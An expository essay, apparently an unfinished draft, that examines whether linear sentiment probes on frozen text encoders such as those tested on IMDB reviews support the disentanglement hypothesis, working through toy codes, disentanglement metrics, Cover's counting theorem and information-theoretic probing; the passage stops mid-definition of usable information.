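# Testing the Disentanglement Hypothesis with Sentiment Probes

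## The hypothesis and the sentiment test

The disentanglement hypothesis in machine learning is that a good representation of data separates the properties in which items differ, so cleanly that a very simple classifier can identify any one of them. The representation is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Programs that sort texts, images or sounds usually turn each item into a vector first and work on that instead of the raw data. Researchers call the properties factors of variation. In film reviews, they include the film's genre and the reviewer's sentiment, meaning whether the reviewer liked the film. People usually use sentiment to test the hypothesis for text, because reviews on the web come with star ratings that can be used to check the classifier's answers.

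Holmer and Marfurt (2018), in *Explaining Away Syntactic Structure in Semantic Document Representations*, state the hypothesis and their test of it in two sentences. They call it a "popular view" that a good representation disentangles the factors of variation and makes them linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the classes without error. They test this "for the dimension of sentiment". Their paper is mostly about a new way to compute document vectors, and they took the sentiment task from earlier work by Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov. They learned a vector of 100 numbers for each of 100,000 film reviews from the text alone, fitted a linear classifier to the vectors of 25,000 reviews with known sentiment, and tested it on another 25,000. The classifier got between 81 and 90 percent right, depending on how they had produced the vectors. Whether this accuracy supports the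 hypothesis depends on several assumptions that they leave out of the two sentences.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) hypothesised that some representations serve a classifier better than others because representations "entangle and hide" the explanatory factors behind the data to different degrees. At the time, much of the work in applied machine learning was feature engineering, in which people designed a classifier's inputs by hand. Bengio and colleagues wanted learning algorithms to find those inputs instead. They gave the example of an image, in which light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact, and a shadow can look like the edge of an object. Factors also interact in text. The word "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller's plot but a complaint about a car's brakes, so its bearing on sentiment depends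 on the product under review.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish disentangling from invariance. An invariant representation drops whatever is irrelevant to the task at hand. They would rather disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical, because it is hard to know in advance which factors a later task will need. This creates a difficulty for any test that measures only sentiment, because an invariant encoder that kept a review's sentiment and discarded everything else would score very well.

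In the 2012 review, the linear part of the hypothesis is a separate assumption from disentanglement. The review lists ten general assumptions about the world that a learning algorithm could exploit. One is that several underlying factors generate the data. The last is that in a good high-level representation, the factors relate to each other through simple, typically linear dependencies. Bengio and colleagues add that anyone who puts a linear predictor on top of a learned representation assumes this. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) made linearity part of the meaning of disentanglement. There, a representation disentangles the factors if a simple transformation of it, such as a linear one, can predict them, ideally from only a few of its elements. As evidence, Bengio reports that in an encoder trained on Amazon customer comments, some elements specialised in the type of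 product and others in the sentiment, though the separation was never perfect.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn disentanglement into a training criterion, and whether it requires anything beyond fitting a good model of the data. In the experiments on text, researchers train the encoder on some other task and then examine the representations it produces.

### Encoders trained on text alone

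An encoder is a function, learned from data, that turns a text x into a vector h = f(x). This vector is called the representation of the text, and each of its coordinates is called a unit. Training adjusts the numbers in the function, called parameters, step by step until the encoder does well at some task. When an encoder is trained without labels, the task requires only text, so training uses no information about which reviews are positive.

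The most familiar task of this kind is predicting the next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the words "so long and thanks for", after which a language model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To arrive at such numbers, the model first turns the context into a vector z. Every word w in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, x_w, and a constant b_w. From these the model computes a score for each word,

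s(w) = x_w · z + b_w,

where the dot means: multiply the matching coordinates and add up the products. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities,

p(w | context) = exp(s(w)) / Σ_v exp(s(v)),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of the entire text, and training adjusts the parameters so that the texts in the collection become more probable. The text itself supplies the right answer at every position.

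A model of this sort doesn't necessarily produce a single vector for a whole document, but researchers can design it to do so. Three of the four models that Holmer and Marfurt compared use one vector per review when predicting that review's words. Holmer and Marfurt later pass that vector to the classifier.

Reconstruction is the other common training task. Here the encoder f has a partner, the decoder g, which maps the vector back to a text or to some numerical record of one. Training reduces the discrepancy L(x, g(f(x))) between the original and its reconstruction. There is an obvious way for this to go wrong: if the vector is large enough, f and g can simply copy the input, with no error and nothing learned. Bengio and colleagues describe several remedies. The oldest is to make the vector small. The denoising autoencoder, which Pascal Vincent and others introduced in 2008, corrupts the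 input instead. A random procedure turns x into a damaged version x̃, often by setting some entries to zero, and training minimises

L(x, g(f(x̃))),

averaged over many random corruptions. The input is damaged but the target is clean, so copying no longer works. Suppose the record of a review is a list of the words that occur in it. The encoder receives the list with some words deleted, and the decoder has to restore them, which it can do only if the vector carries information about which words tend to go together. Once training is over, the decoder has no further use in the sentiment test.

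### The linear classifier and the frozen encoder

A linear classifier takes the vector h, multiplies each unit by a weight, and adds the results to a constant:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The classifier outputs "positive" if s is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The points where s is exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line for two units and a plane for three. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, also converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so confidence grows with distance from the hyperplane. With weights of 2 and −1, a constant of zero and a vector (1.5, 0.5), s is 2.5 and the probability of "positive" is 0.92. Real vectors are longer, but the arithmetic is the same. In an example from Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on auxiliary models for interpretability, the vector for "This movie was terrible" has 768 numbers, and a linear classifier labels it negative with 98 percent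 confidence.

People choose a linear classifier because it can do very little by itself. For example, if reviews were positive when exactly one of two units was high and negative otherwise, the two units together would determine the answer, but the classifier would fail because no straight line would divide the classes. Bengio and colleagues expect the mapping from input to representation to do the difficult part, "unfolding" complicated shapes in the data until the relations between factors become simple. On this view, when a linear classifier succeeds, it is mostly because of the encoder.

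The credit is only meaningful if the encoder stays fixed while the classifier learns. In the lecture slides *Probing / interpretability*, Iyyer (2024) defines a probe task as training a classifier on an encoder's representations without further tuning the encoder. Practitioners call leaving the encoder untuned "freezing" it. Each review then has one fixed vector, and the sentiment labels determine only the classifier's weights and constant, which total 101 numbers for 100 units. A linear classifier trained this way is a linear probe.

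If the model's weights were not frozen, high accuracy would be evidence that training on the labels worked, but it would not show what a model can learn from text alone. A neural network trained to classify reviews typically ends in its own linear classifier, so training pushes the layers below it towards vectors that a hyperplane can divide.

### The film reviews

Holmer and Marfurt's test uses reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), where users rate films from one to ten stars. Maas, Daly and colleagues assembled the collection in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011). It contains 25,000 positive reviews, 25,000 negative ones and 50,000 without labels. Half of each labelled class is for training a classifier and half for testing it. Since the classes are equal in size, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A difference of 0.1 percentage points corresponds to 25 of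 the 25,000 test reviews.

The labels are based on star ratings. According to the dataset's README file, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a negative review has at most four stars and a positive one at least seven, so reviews with five or six stars are in neither class. The unlabelled part includes reviews of every rating, half of them above five stars and half at five or below. An encoder trained on the whole collection is therefore trained on some lukewarm reviews, but the probe never has to classify one. This makes the test easier than the phrase "the dimension of sentiment" suggests, because a probe could score perfectly even if the vectors didn't place a six-star review between a three-star and a nine-star one.

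Maas and colleagues took more care over a different weakness, the overlap in films between training and test data. In an older benchmark of 2,000 reviews by Bo Pang and Lillian Lee, they found that 1,299 reviews were of films with more than one review. There were 406 such films, and for 249 of them every review had the same label. With the usual random splits, about half of the test reviews matched a training review in both film and label. A classifier could therefore do well by learning to associate a particular character's name with praise. The IMDB collection has at most 30 reviews of any film, and no film appears in both the labelled training set and the test set.

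One kind of overlap remains because of how researchers use the data. Holmer and Marfurt, following Le and Mikolov, trained their encoders on all 100,000 reviews, including the text of the 25,000 test reviews. This leaks no labels, but it means that only the probe has not seen the test reviews. The accuracy is therefore not quite what it would be on entirely new reviews.

This collection is a slightly odd testing ground for the disentanglement hypothesis, because Maas and colleagues built it for a paper that starts from nearly the opposite view. They argue that vectors learned without labels largely fail to capture sentiment. Their own unlabelled model put "wonderful" close to "amazing" but, they say, did not capture that both are strongly positive words, at the opposite end of a scale from "terrible" and "awful". They therefore used star ratings to train the vectors, which the sentiment test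 does not allow.

### From the hypothesis to a high score, and back

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the test runs as follows.

1. A good encoder disentangles the factors of variation in its data.
2. A disentangled factor is linearly separable.
3. Sentiment is a factor of variation in reviews.
4. The accuracy of a linear probe on unseen texts measures linear separability.

Therefore a good encoder should score high when a linear probe predicts sentiment from its vectors.

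The word "good" in the first premise can be read in two ways. Bengio and colleagues propose that a good representation is one that disentangles the underlying factors. If they are defining "good", the premise is true by definition, and a probe score can at most show whether a particular encoder is good. For the experiment to test the hypothesis itself, "good" has to mean something measured separately, such as how well the encoder predicts words or how useful its vectors are for other tasks. The test would then be whether encoders that are better by that measure also get higher sentiment scores, which a single accuracy figure cannot show.

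The second premise is nearly true by definition on Bengio's 2013 account, but the 2012 review treats linearity as a separate assumption, so on that account the premise still has to be argued for. The fourth premise needs to be read more loosely than it is worded, because strict separability either holds or fails, while an accuracy of 90 percent is a partial result.

The premise that sentiment is a factor of reviews looks like the safest of the four. Bengio (2013) suggests that factors might be things one can control separately, and a reviewer can praise or pan the same film. Bengio and colleagues expect different factors to vary mostly independently of one another, but good films get good reviews, and ratings of the same film tend to agree. Maas and colleagues also call sentiment a complex, multi-dimensional concept, which the dataset reduces to a star rating and then to two classes. None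 of this overturns the premise, but "sentiment" in the conclusion means something narrower than the everyday word.

Suppose all four premises hold. A low score would then count against the encoder: it was not a good one. What people usually want to conclude, however, runs the other way, from a high score to an encoder that has disentangled sentiment. The four premises do not license that step, any more than "if it rained, the street is wet" shows that a wet street means rain. The reverse inference needs a further premise:

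5. The score would be low if the encoder had not disentangled sentiment.

How strongly a high score supports the hypothesis depends on how likely an encoder that has not disentangled sentiment is to reach the same score. Someone might think an encoder is equally likely to have disentangled sentiment or not, and expect a high score with probability 0.95 if it has. If an encoder that has not would reach that score with probability 0.1, seeing it should raise this person's confidence that the encoder has disentangled sentiment from 50 to about 90 percent. If that probability is 0.9, the same score should raise their confidence only to about 51 percent.

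The truth may lie nearer the second case, because reviewers who dislike a film often use words like "terrible". A linear classifier given only the word counts of each review, with no encoder, could exploit that too. To find out how low the score would have been without disentanglement, one has to measure it on something that has not disentangled sentiment.

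## Disentangled, separable, decodable: how the properties differ

The argument's second premise, that a disentangled factor is linearly separable, is false as stated, and so is its converse. Vectors with two units are enough to give a counterexample to each.

### Definitions

Suppose a list of factors of variation z = (z₁, …, z_K) determines each text x, so that x = g(z), and let h = f(x) be the text's representation, as before. People who build artificial datasets choose the list themselves, but for real reviews we only assume that such a list exists, and nobody has written it out.

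In the unit-level sense of disentanglement, each unit belongs to one factor. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, define a disentangled representation as one whose single units are sensitive to changes in single factors and relatively invariant to changes in the others. Ideally, every unit j is a function of just one factor k:

h_j = φ_j(z_k).

A well-known claim of this type is that a single unit in a language model, the "sentiment neuron", tracks the sentiment of reviews.

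In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) call a representation disentangled if it decomposes into independent subspaces, each of which changes only when its own factor changes. A subspace can have any number of dimensions, and they explicitly accept rotated axes, so in this subspace sense the units don't have to line up with the factors.

An encoder is invariant to a factor if changing that factor alone does not change the vector: f(g(z)) = f(g(z′)) whenever z and z′ differ only in z_k. In a disentangled representation, the individual units have this property. The unit for product type does not change with sentiment, but the whole vector still contains both, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer disentangling to invariance. Invariance is also useless as the only goal of training without labels because, as Qi and Luo (2019) point out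 in *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era*, an encoder could satisfy it by producing the same vector for every input.

The other two properties concern a label y, which is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The classes are linearly separable if some weights w and constant b give

y(w · h + b) > 0

for every review. Sentiment is linearly decodable if some w and b satisfy the inequality for clearly more unseen reviews than guessing would. Neither definition mentions any factor other than sentiment, or restricts which units the weights may draw on, so it would be surprising if either amounted to disentanglement.

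### Four small codes

Let s be the sentiment of a review and p the type of product, with p = +1 for a book and p = −1 for a kettle. All four combinations are equally common.

The plain code, h = (s, p), is disentangled, separable and decodable. Each factor has its own unit, so a probe can classify either factor from one number.

The rotated code is the plain code turned by 45 degrees:

h = ((s + p)/√2, (s − p)/√2).

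Positive book reviews are now at (√2, 0), positive kettle reviews at (0, √2), negative book reviews at (0, −√2) and negative kettle reviews at (−√2, 0). Adding the two units gives √2·s and subtracting the second from the first gives √2·p, so a linear probe still classifies both factors perfectly. But neither factor has its own unit, so a threshold on a single unit can classify at most three of the four kinds of review correctly, for either sentiment or product type.

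Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) show more generally in *DCI-ES* that if linear predictors recover all the factors perfectly, the code equals the factors up to an invertible linear transformation. This supports disentanglement in the subspace sense, since the two diagonals of the rotated code serve as subspaces for s and p. It doesn't establish that each unit encodes a single factor. It also requires a perfect predictor for every factor, and a sentiment probe covers only one.

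The multiplied code, h = (s, s·p), shows that a factor nobody probes can fail to be linearly separable even when sentiment has its own unit. The code loses no information, because multiplying the two units gives p. But product type is now an exclusive-or, with book reviews at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and kettle reviews at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a linear score were positive for both kinds of book review, adding the two scores would cancel the weighted terms and give 2b > 0. If it were also negative for both kinds of kettle review, adding those scores would give 2b < 0. No linear score can satisfy both conditions, and the best one classifies three of the four kinds of review correctly.

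A sentiment probe scores 100 percent on both the plain and multiplied codes, but a stricter test can distinguish them. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes such a test for shapes and colours, in which a linear decoder learns to recognise the shape of red objects and is then scored on blue ones. The equivalent here is to train the sentiment probe on book reviews and test it on kettle reviews. With the plain and rotated codes, it classifies every kettle review correctly. With the multiplied code, the two units are always equal in the book reviews, so ordinary logistic regression gives them equal weight. The units have opposite signs in the kettle reviews, so every score is zero and the probe can only guess.

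The scrambled code goes wrong in the opposite way. Let the reviews have one, two, four or five stars, and let one unit contain the star rating and nothing else, coded as follows:

1 → 0, 2 → 2, 4 → 1, 5 → 3.

A second unit contains p, the product type. The code is disentangled in the strictest sense, but sorting the reviews by the first unit's value puts them in the order negative, positive, negative, positive. The best threshold on that unit classifies three of the four correctly, and the product-type unit can't help.

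So neither disentanglement nor a perfect probe score implies the other. The scrambled code is a counterexample to a 2017 claim by Higgins and colleagues that encoding factors in separate units would allow "robust classification even using very simple linear classifiers". Their example is a classifier that relies on an object's shape and does equally well when size or colour varies. They are right about the robustness, since a probe on the scrambled code is exactly as accurate for books as for kettles, but it is not very accurate for either.

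### Assumptions that rescue the premise

The simplest fix is to require a monotone coding, in which the unit's value always rises or always falls as the star rating increases. Any threshold between two and four stars then corresponds to a threshold on the unit's value, even if the coding spaces the ratings unevenly.

Eastwood and colleagues show that even perfect disentanglement scores determine each factor only up to an invertible re-coding, which may scramble the order of its values. If a factor occupies one unit and both the factor and the re-coding are continuous, the re-coding must be monotone, so scrambling requires discrete values or sudden jumps. But when disentanglement is defined by subspaces, a factor may follow a curve through several dimensions, and there may be no hyperplane that divides its values at the right point. Higgins and colleagues accordingly treated linearity as an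 additional property in 2018, with a separate definition for representations that have it.

Pinchaud (2012), in *Unsupervised pre-training helps to conserve views from input distribution*, proves that a different condition is sufficient. If every unit is 0 or 1, the code determines the label, and the units are independent of one another given the label, then a hyperplane separates each class from the rest.

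The proof is short. Within one class, some units are always 1, some are always 0, and the others vary. Because the varying units are independent, every combination of their values occurs, so the class fills a whole face of the cube of possible codes. Two classes can't share a code, so their faces don't touch, which means that some unit is always 1 in one class and always 0 in the other. Now take any code and let m be the number of units at which it departs from the fixed values of the class. The score

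1 − 2m

is linear in the units. It is 1 for every member of the class and −1 or lower for everything else.

The multiplied code shows how the independence condition can fail. Its two units are always equal among books, so they are not independent given product type, and product type is not separable. Given sentiment, the first unit is constant and the second varies freely, so the theorem applies and sentiment is separable. The scrambled code violates the condition that units be binary. Writing its values 0, 2, 1 and 3 in binary as 00, 10, 01 and 11, with one unit per digit, makes the last digit the sentiment.

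Encoders of real reviews are unlikely to meet Pinchaud's condition exactly. For example, one unit might respond to words about plots and another to words about authors. Both would tend to be high for book reviews, whatever the sentiment, so they would remain correlated once the label is known. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a probe may still do well without it, though the theorem would not then explain the result.

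### Scores for disentanglement

With artificial data, where the factors are known, researchers can measure disentanglement directly. The score that Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017 works like this:

1. Pick a factor, say size, and generate pairs of images that agree in size and differ at random in everything else.
2. Encode both images, take the absolute difference between the two vectors unit by unit, and average over many pairs. A unit that contains only size will have an average difference of zero.
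3. Train a linear classifier to name the chosen factor from these averages. Its accuracy is the score.

On the plain code, the average differences are (0, 1) when sentiment is held fixed and (1, 0) when product type is held fixed, so the classifier is always right.

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found that this score can reach 100 percent even when the encoder has disentangled only K − 1 of the K factors. The invariant code h = s is the simplest example. Its average difference is 0 if sentiment is fixed and 1 if product type is fixed, so the classifier never errs, though the code contains nothing about the product. Kim and Mnih also show a trained model that captured horizontal position, vertical position and scale in images of simple shapes and scored 100 percent even though it ignored orientation.

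In their replacement, Kim and Mnih fix one factor, find the unit that varies least relative to its usual spread, and use that unit's position in the vector to predict which factor was fixed. The code h = s has only one unit, so the position is the same for both factors and the score is no better than chance. An entangled code can still get a perfect score. In the code (s + p/2, p + s/2), both units respond to both factors, but the first varies least when sentiment is fixed and the second varies least when product type is fixed.

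*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) proposes a test that catches this. A classifier that uses only the unit that best predicts the factor should be as accurate as one that uses all units, and a classifier that uses only the other units should do badly. In the code just given, the first unit can classify sentiment by itself. But the code fails the test because the second unit also classifies three of the four kinds of review correctly with a single threshold, and all four with a more flexible rule.

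Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, evaluate representations with three separate scores. They train a predictor for each factor and build a table of importances, where R_ij measures how much the predictor for factor j relies on unit i. For a linear predictor, R_ij can be the absolute value of the unit's weight.

*Disentanglement* is the degree to which a unit serves only one factor. Dividing the unit's importances by their sum gives shares P_ij, and the unit's score is one minus the entropy of the shares:

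D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij.

A unit's score is 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The overall score is the average of the unit scores, weighted by each unit's importance.

*Completeness* is the same calculation done for a given factor, over the units that contribute to it. It is 1 if only one unit contributes and 0 if all units contribute equally.

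*Informativeness* depends on the error of the predictions themselves.

For each of the four codes, the table gives the disentanglement score and the best accuracy of a linear probe. The scores are computed with predictors flexible enough to recover every factor.

| Code | Disentanglement score | Probe for sentiment | Probe for product type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Rotated | 0 | 100% | 100% |
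| Multiplied | 0.31 | 100% | 75% |
| Scrambled | 1 | 75% | 100% |

The figure of 0.31 assumes that the two units of the multiplied code are equally important for predicting product type. The first unit then has all the importance for sentiment and half the importance for product type, and it scores only 0.08. The unit s·p scores 1 because it is useful only for predicting product type, even though its value also changes with sentiment. So importance for prediction is not quite the same as sensitivity to a factor, which is what the 2017 definition is about.

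In these terms, a sentiment probe uses a linear predictor to measure informativeness for one factor. Eastwood and Williams note that such a predictor can extract only information that the code represents explicitly, so informativeness measured this way overlaps somewhat with disentanglement. The choice of predictor also changes the disentanglement score. In their experiment on computer-generated pictures of a teapot, β-VAE scored 0.66 with a linear predictor and 0.90 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

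### Why text is harder to score

All of these scores need labels for the factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) computes the Eastwood–Williams scores by fitting a predictor for each factor on 10,000 examples. Labelled examples are easy to get when a graphics program produces the images. For text, Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021) write in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* that a dataset would have to provide a list of factors, the possible values of each, and, for every value, texts that have it while everything else is arbitrary. Sentiment labels cover one factor. Someone would still have to choose the others, and then find or write a positive and a negative review for every combination of their values.

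Zhang and colleagues found no text dataset of this kind, so they made two. One contains 720,000 sentences of the form "in [year], [name] was a [occupation] in [city]", with two variations in word order. The other consists of grammatical patterns filled with words from short lists. They deliberately left out meaning as a factor in the second dataset because isolating it would probably involve several dimensions at once and require new scores. The best-controlled data for disentanglement in text therefore leave out factors like sentiment.

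Disentanglement scores can differ widely even when the factors are known. Zhang and colleagues built an ideal code by hand for a toy dataset with four factors, giving each factor its own unit, and ran six published scores on it. Three gave the maximum of 100, and the others gave 81.05, 66.47 and 4.68. When they gave each factor two units instead of one, the score that had been 81.05 fell to 5.73. On the encoders they trained, score differences between models were small compared with the variation between random starting points of the same model.

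Zhang and colleagues also came close to testing the first premise, that good encoders disentangle. They trained four kinds of encoder on encyclopedia entries and on questions from Yahoo, froze them, and trained topic classifiers on the vectors. The kind that had done best on the year-and-city sentences also gave the best classification. This is encouraging, but it had done poorly on the grammatical patterns, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its sparse vectors, rather than disentanglement, may explain the result.

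Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, offer a more practical route for natural text. They reject the usual assumptions that the true factors are known and that each should have one dimension. Their method needs labels for only two concepts, and it works with subspaces. For sentiment and product type, one would first estimate a sentiment subspace and then train four probes:

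- for sentiment inside the subspace, where it should do well (retention);
- for sentiment in what remains of the vector, where it should do badly (leakage);
- for product type inside the subspace, where its error should be high (purity);
- for product type in what remains, where its error should be low (interference).

They tried this with gender and profession in short biographies, using vectors from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The subspace defined by a logistic regression's weights retained as much information about gender as the full vector did, but considerable information about gender also remained outside it. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, found a different subspace that retained the information equally well and left almost none outside. The directions a probe uses are therefore not necessarily where the model stores a concept, because the concept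 may be recoverable from several subspaces.

### Whether sentiment is one factor

The third premise, that sentiment is a factor of variation in reviews, depends on what counts as a factor, and Higgins and colleagues reported in 2018 that the field had little agreement about that. On their definition, a representation is disentangled only relative to a chosen way of dividing up the changes that can happen. Someone who took s and s·p as the factors would call the multiplied code perfectly disentangled. If all four kinds of review are equally common, s and s·p are statistically independent, just as s and p are, so the frequencies don't favour either choice. This is a small instance of the theorem that disentangled factors can't be learned without labels unless one adds further assumptions. People choose "sentiment" and "product type" because they care about those properties.

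A rating's sentiment has a polarity, for or against, and an intensity. Subtracting three from the number of stars turns ratings of one, two, four and five into −2, −1, 1 and 2, where the sign is the polarity and the size is the intensity. An encoder could have a single unit for this number, or one unit for polarity and another for intensity. A probe for positive against negative scores perfectly on both encoders. A probe for strong against mild opinions scores perfectly only on the two-unit encoder. On the single unit, the mild opinions lie between the strong ones, so the best threshold gets three of the four ratings right. Whether the single-unit encoder has disentangled sentiment depends on whether intensity is a separate factor, which a test on two classes can't settle.

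Mixed opinions are a harder case. Reviewers might judge a film's acting, plot and photography each as good or bad, with the majority deciding the overall verdict. An encoder with one unit for each of the three opinions has no unit for overall sentiment. A linear probe still scores 100 percent by adding up the three units, while any one unit alone scores 75. I would be reluctant to call that encoder entangled, since it separates the opinions reviewers hold, but the probe's high score is not evidence that overall sentiment is one of the encoder's factors.

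Bengio and colleagues expect hierarchies in which more abstract concepts are defined in terms of less abstract ones. Kim and Mnih concede that the unit-level definition of disentanglement allows neither hierarchies nor correlations among factors, and that it suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets.

Correlation between concepts is the difficulty that most directly affects a probe score. Suppose a hypothetical collection has equal numbers of documentary and horror film reviews, and that 80 percent of the documentary reviews are positive and 80 percent of the horror reviews are negative. An encoder that recorded only the genre would let a probe reach 80 percent accuracy on sentiment. The correlation also limits disentanglement scores. Even a subspace containing only sentiment would predict the genre correctly 80 percent of the time, so a purity test could never show the 50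 percent error expected of unrelated concepts. Naowarat and colleagues warn that high purity and low interference cannot be achieved if the concepts are entangled.

If the training and test reviews had equal numbers of positive and negative examples within each genre, genre alone would not help a probe predict sentiment, and the probe's accuracy on the genre-only encoder would fall to 50 percent. The IMDB collection is balanced overall, but not necessarily within each genre.

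## What the accuracy of a linear probe measures

The argument's fourth premise is that a linear probe's accuracy on unseen texts measures linear separability. Measuring that accuracy involves several choices, some of which can change the score even if the encoder stays the same.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte at a time, then probed it for sentiment. Probing a model like theirs usually takes four steps.

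1. Extract the vectors. Run each labelled text through the frozen encoder and keep the result. Radford and colleagues kept the model's internal state after the last byte, which is 4,096 numbers, and squashed each number into the range from −1 to 1.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the training texts, by finding the weights w and constant b that minimise the loss J given below.
3. Choose the penalty strength λ. Repeat step 2 for several values of λ, and keep the value that gives the best accuracy on validation texts, a labelled set that plays no part in the fitting.
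4. Score the probe on test texts that played no part in steps 2 and 3.

For n training texts with labels y of +1 or −1, the loss is

J(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + λR(w).

The first part is the average error over the texts. A text's error is close to zero when its score has the right sign and is far from zero. The second part is a penalty on large weights.

Suppose a vector has three units, the fitted weights are (2, 1, −3) and the constant is 0.1. A new review with the vector (0.8, −0.5, 0.2) gets the score

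s = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.6,

so the probe outputs "positive", with a probability of 0.65. If the review really is positive, it adds 0.44 to the sum of errors. If it is negative, it adds 1.04. Accuracy ignores this difference in confidence and counts only whether the sign was right.

The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 14 here, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, which is 6. The L2 penalty pulls a weight towards zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so weights become small but rarely reach zero. The L1 penalty pulls equally strongly however small the weight is, so many weights end up at exactly zero and the probe uses only some of the units. Radford and colleagues chose L1 because it worked better when they had very few labels. They point out that L1 needs fewer examples when most features are irrelevant, which is likely for a model that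 learned to predict bytes.

If a hyperplane separates the training texts, some penalty is necessary. Doubling w and b then leaves every classification unchanged but lowers the average error, so the weights would grow indefinitely without a penalty.

The test score also has sampling error. With 25,000 test reviews and an accuracy near 90 percent, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a gap of 0.1 points between two encoders could easily be due to chance.

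### Separating the training set

A probe that classifies every training text correctly has separated the two classes with a hyperplane. This may mean little, because with enough units a hyperplane can separate almost any labelling of the texts, including a random one.

Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a hyperplane can separate. People usually cite his paper of 1965, though Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier authors with the same count. Take N points and a classifier with d adjustable numbers, meaning one weight per unit plus the constant. Provided the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on a line in the plane, the number of separable labellings is

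C(N, d) = 2 Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Take any separable labelling of the old points. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny shift can put that point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so the labellings that extend in two ways number C(N, d − 1). Hence

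C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1),

and repeating this step leads to the formula.

For the four corners of a square, N is 4 and d is 3, which gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two are the exclusive-or labellings, the pattern that made product type inseparable in the multiplied code.

The share of all 2^N labellings that are separable equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This share is exactly one half when N = 2d. In high dimensions, it drops sharply around that point, from nearly one when N is well below 2d to nearly zero when N is well above it.

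Radford and colleagues tested their encoder on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews with 6,920 sentence-level labels in its two-class version. The encoder has 4,096 units, so with a constant d is 4,097 and the threshold is 8,194 points, well above 6,920. If the vectors are in general position, only about one labelling in 10^53 is not separable, so a probe could fit these sentences perfectly even if the labels were random.

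Holmer and Marfurt's probe had 25,000 training reviews and 100 units, so d is 101 and the threshold is 202. The share of separable labellings is about 10^−7,244. Least squares would fit random labels only slightly better than chance, explaining about 101/25,000 of their variance and classifying roughly 52.5 percent of the training reviews correctly. An accuracy of 80 or 90 percent in this setting must therefore come from a real relation between the vectors and the labels.

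Cover also asked whether a separated training set determines the classes of new points. He called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes both separate the training set but put the new point in different classes. With the 6,920 sentences, a new sentence is ambiguous for practically every separable labelling, so fitting the training labels determines almost nothing about the classes of unseen sentences. Cover's calculation leaves out two things that help in practice: texts of the same class may cluster, and the fitting method may tend to produce some separating hyperplanes rather than others. Radford and colleagues' probe classified 91.8 percent of unseen sentences correctly, which is evidence of such clustering because fitting the training labels could not by itself have produced that accuracy.

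The fourth premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Accuracy on unseen texts estimates how well the best hyperplane would divide the population of texts from which the test set is drawn. The estimate tends to be low, since a hyperplane fitted to limited data can't do better on that population than the best one. Accuracy doesn't show that the encoder is responsible for the separation.

### Encoding cannot add information

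How much the encoder can be responsible for has a strict limit. In information theory, the mutual information I(Y; X) between a label Y and a text X is the number of bits by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the label. For two equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is one bit. The data-processing inequality states that for any function f,

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

An encoder is such a function. It can lose information about a review's sentiment, but it can't add any.

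Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that the two sides are equal if the encoder never gives two texts the same vectors. They consider this a mild assumption for BERT, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Under this assumption, BERT's output contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same reasoning applies to sentiment, even for an encoder with random weights, as long as different reviews get different vectors.

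What an encoder can do is make the information easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in cipher. The messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, but nobody can use it until somebody decrypts them, and decryption adds nothing in the standard sense. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average value of −log₂ p(y | x) that any predictor in the family can reach, and H_V(Y) the lowest value without access to x. The usable information is

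I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

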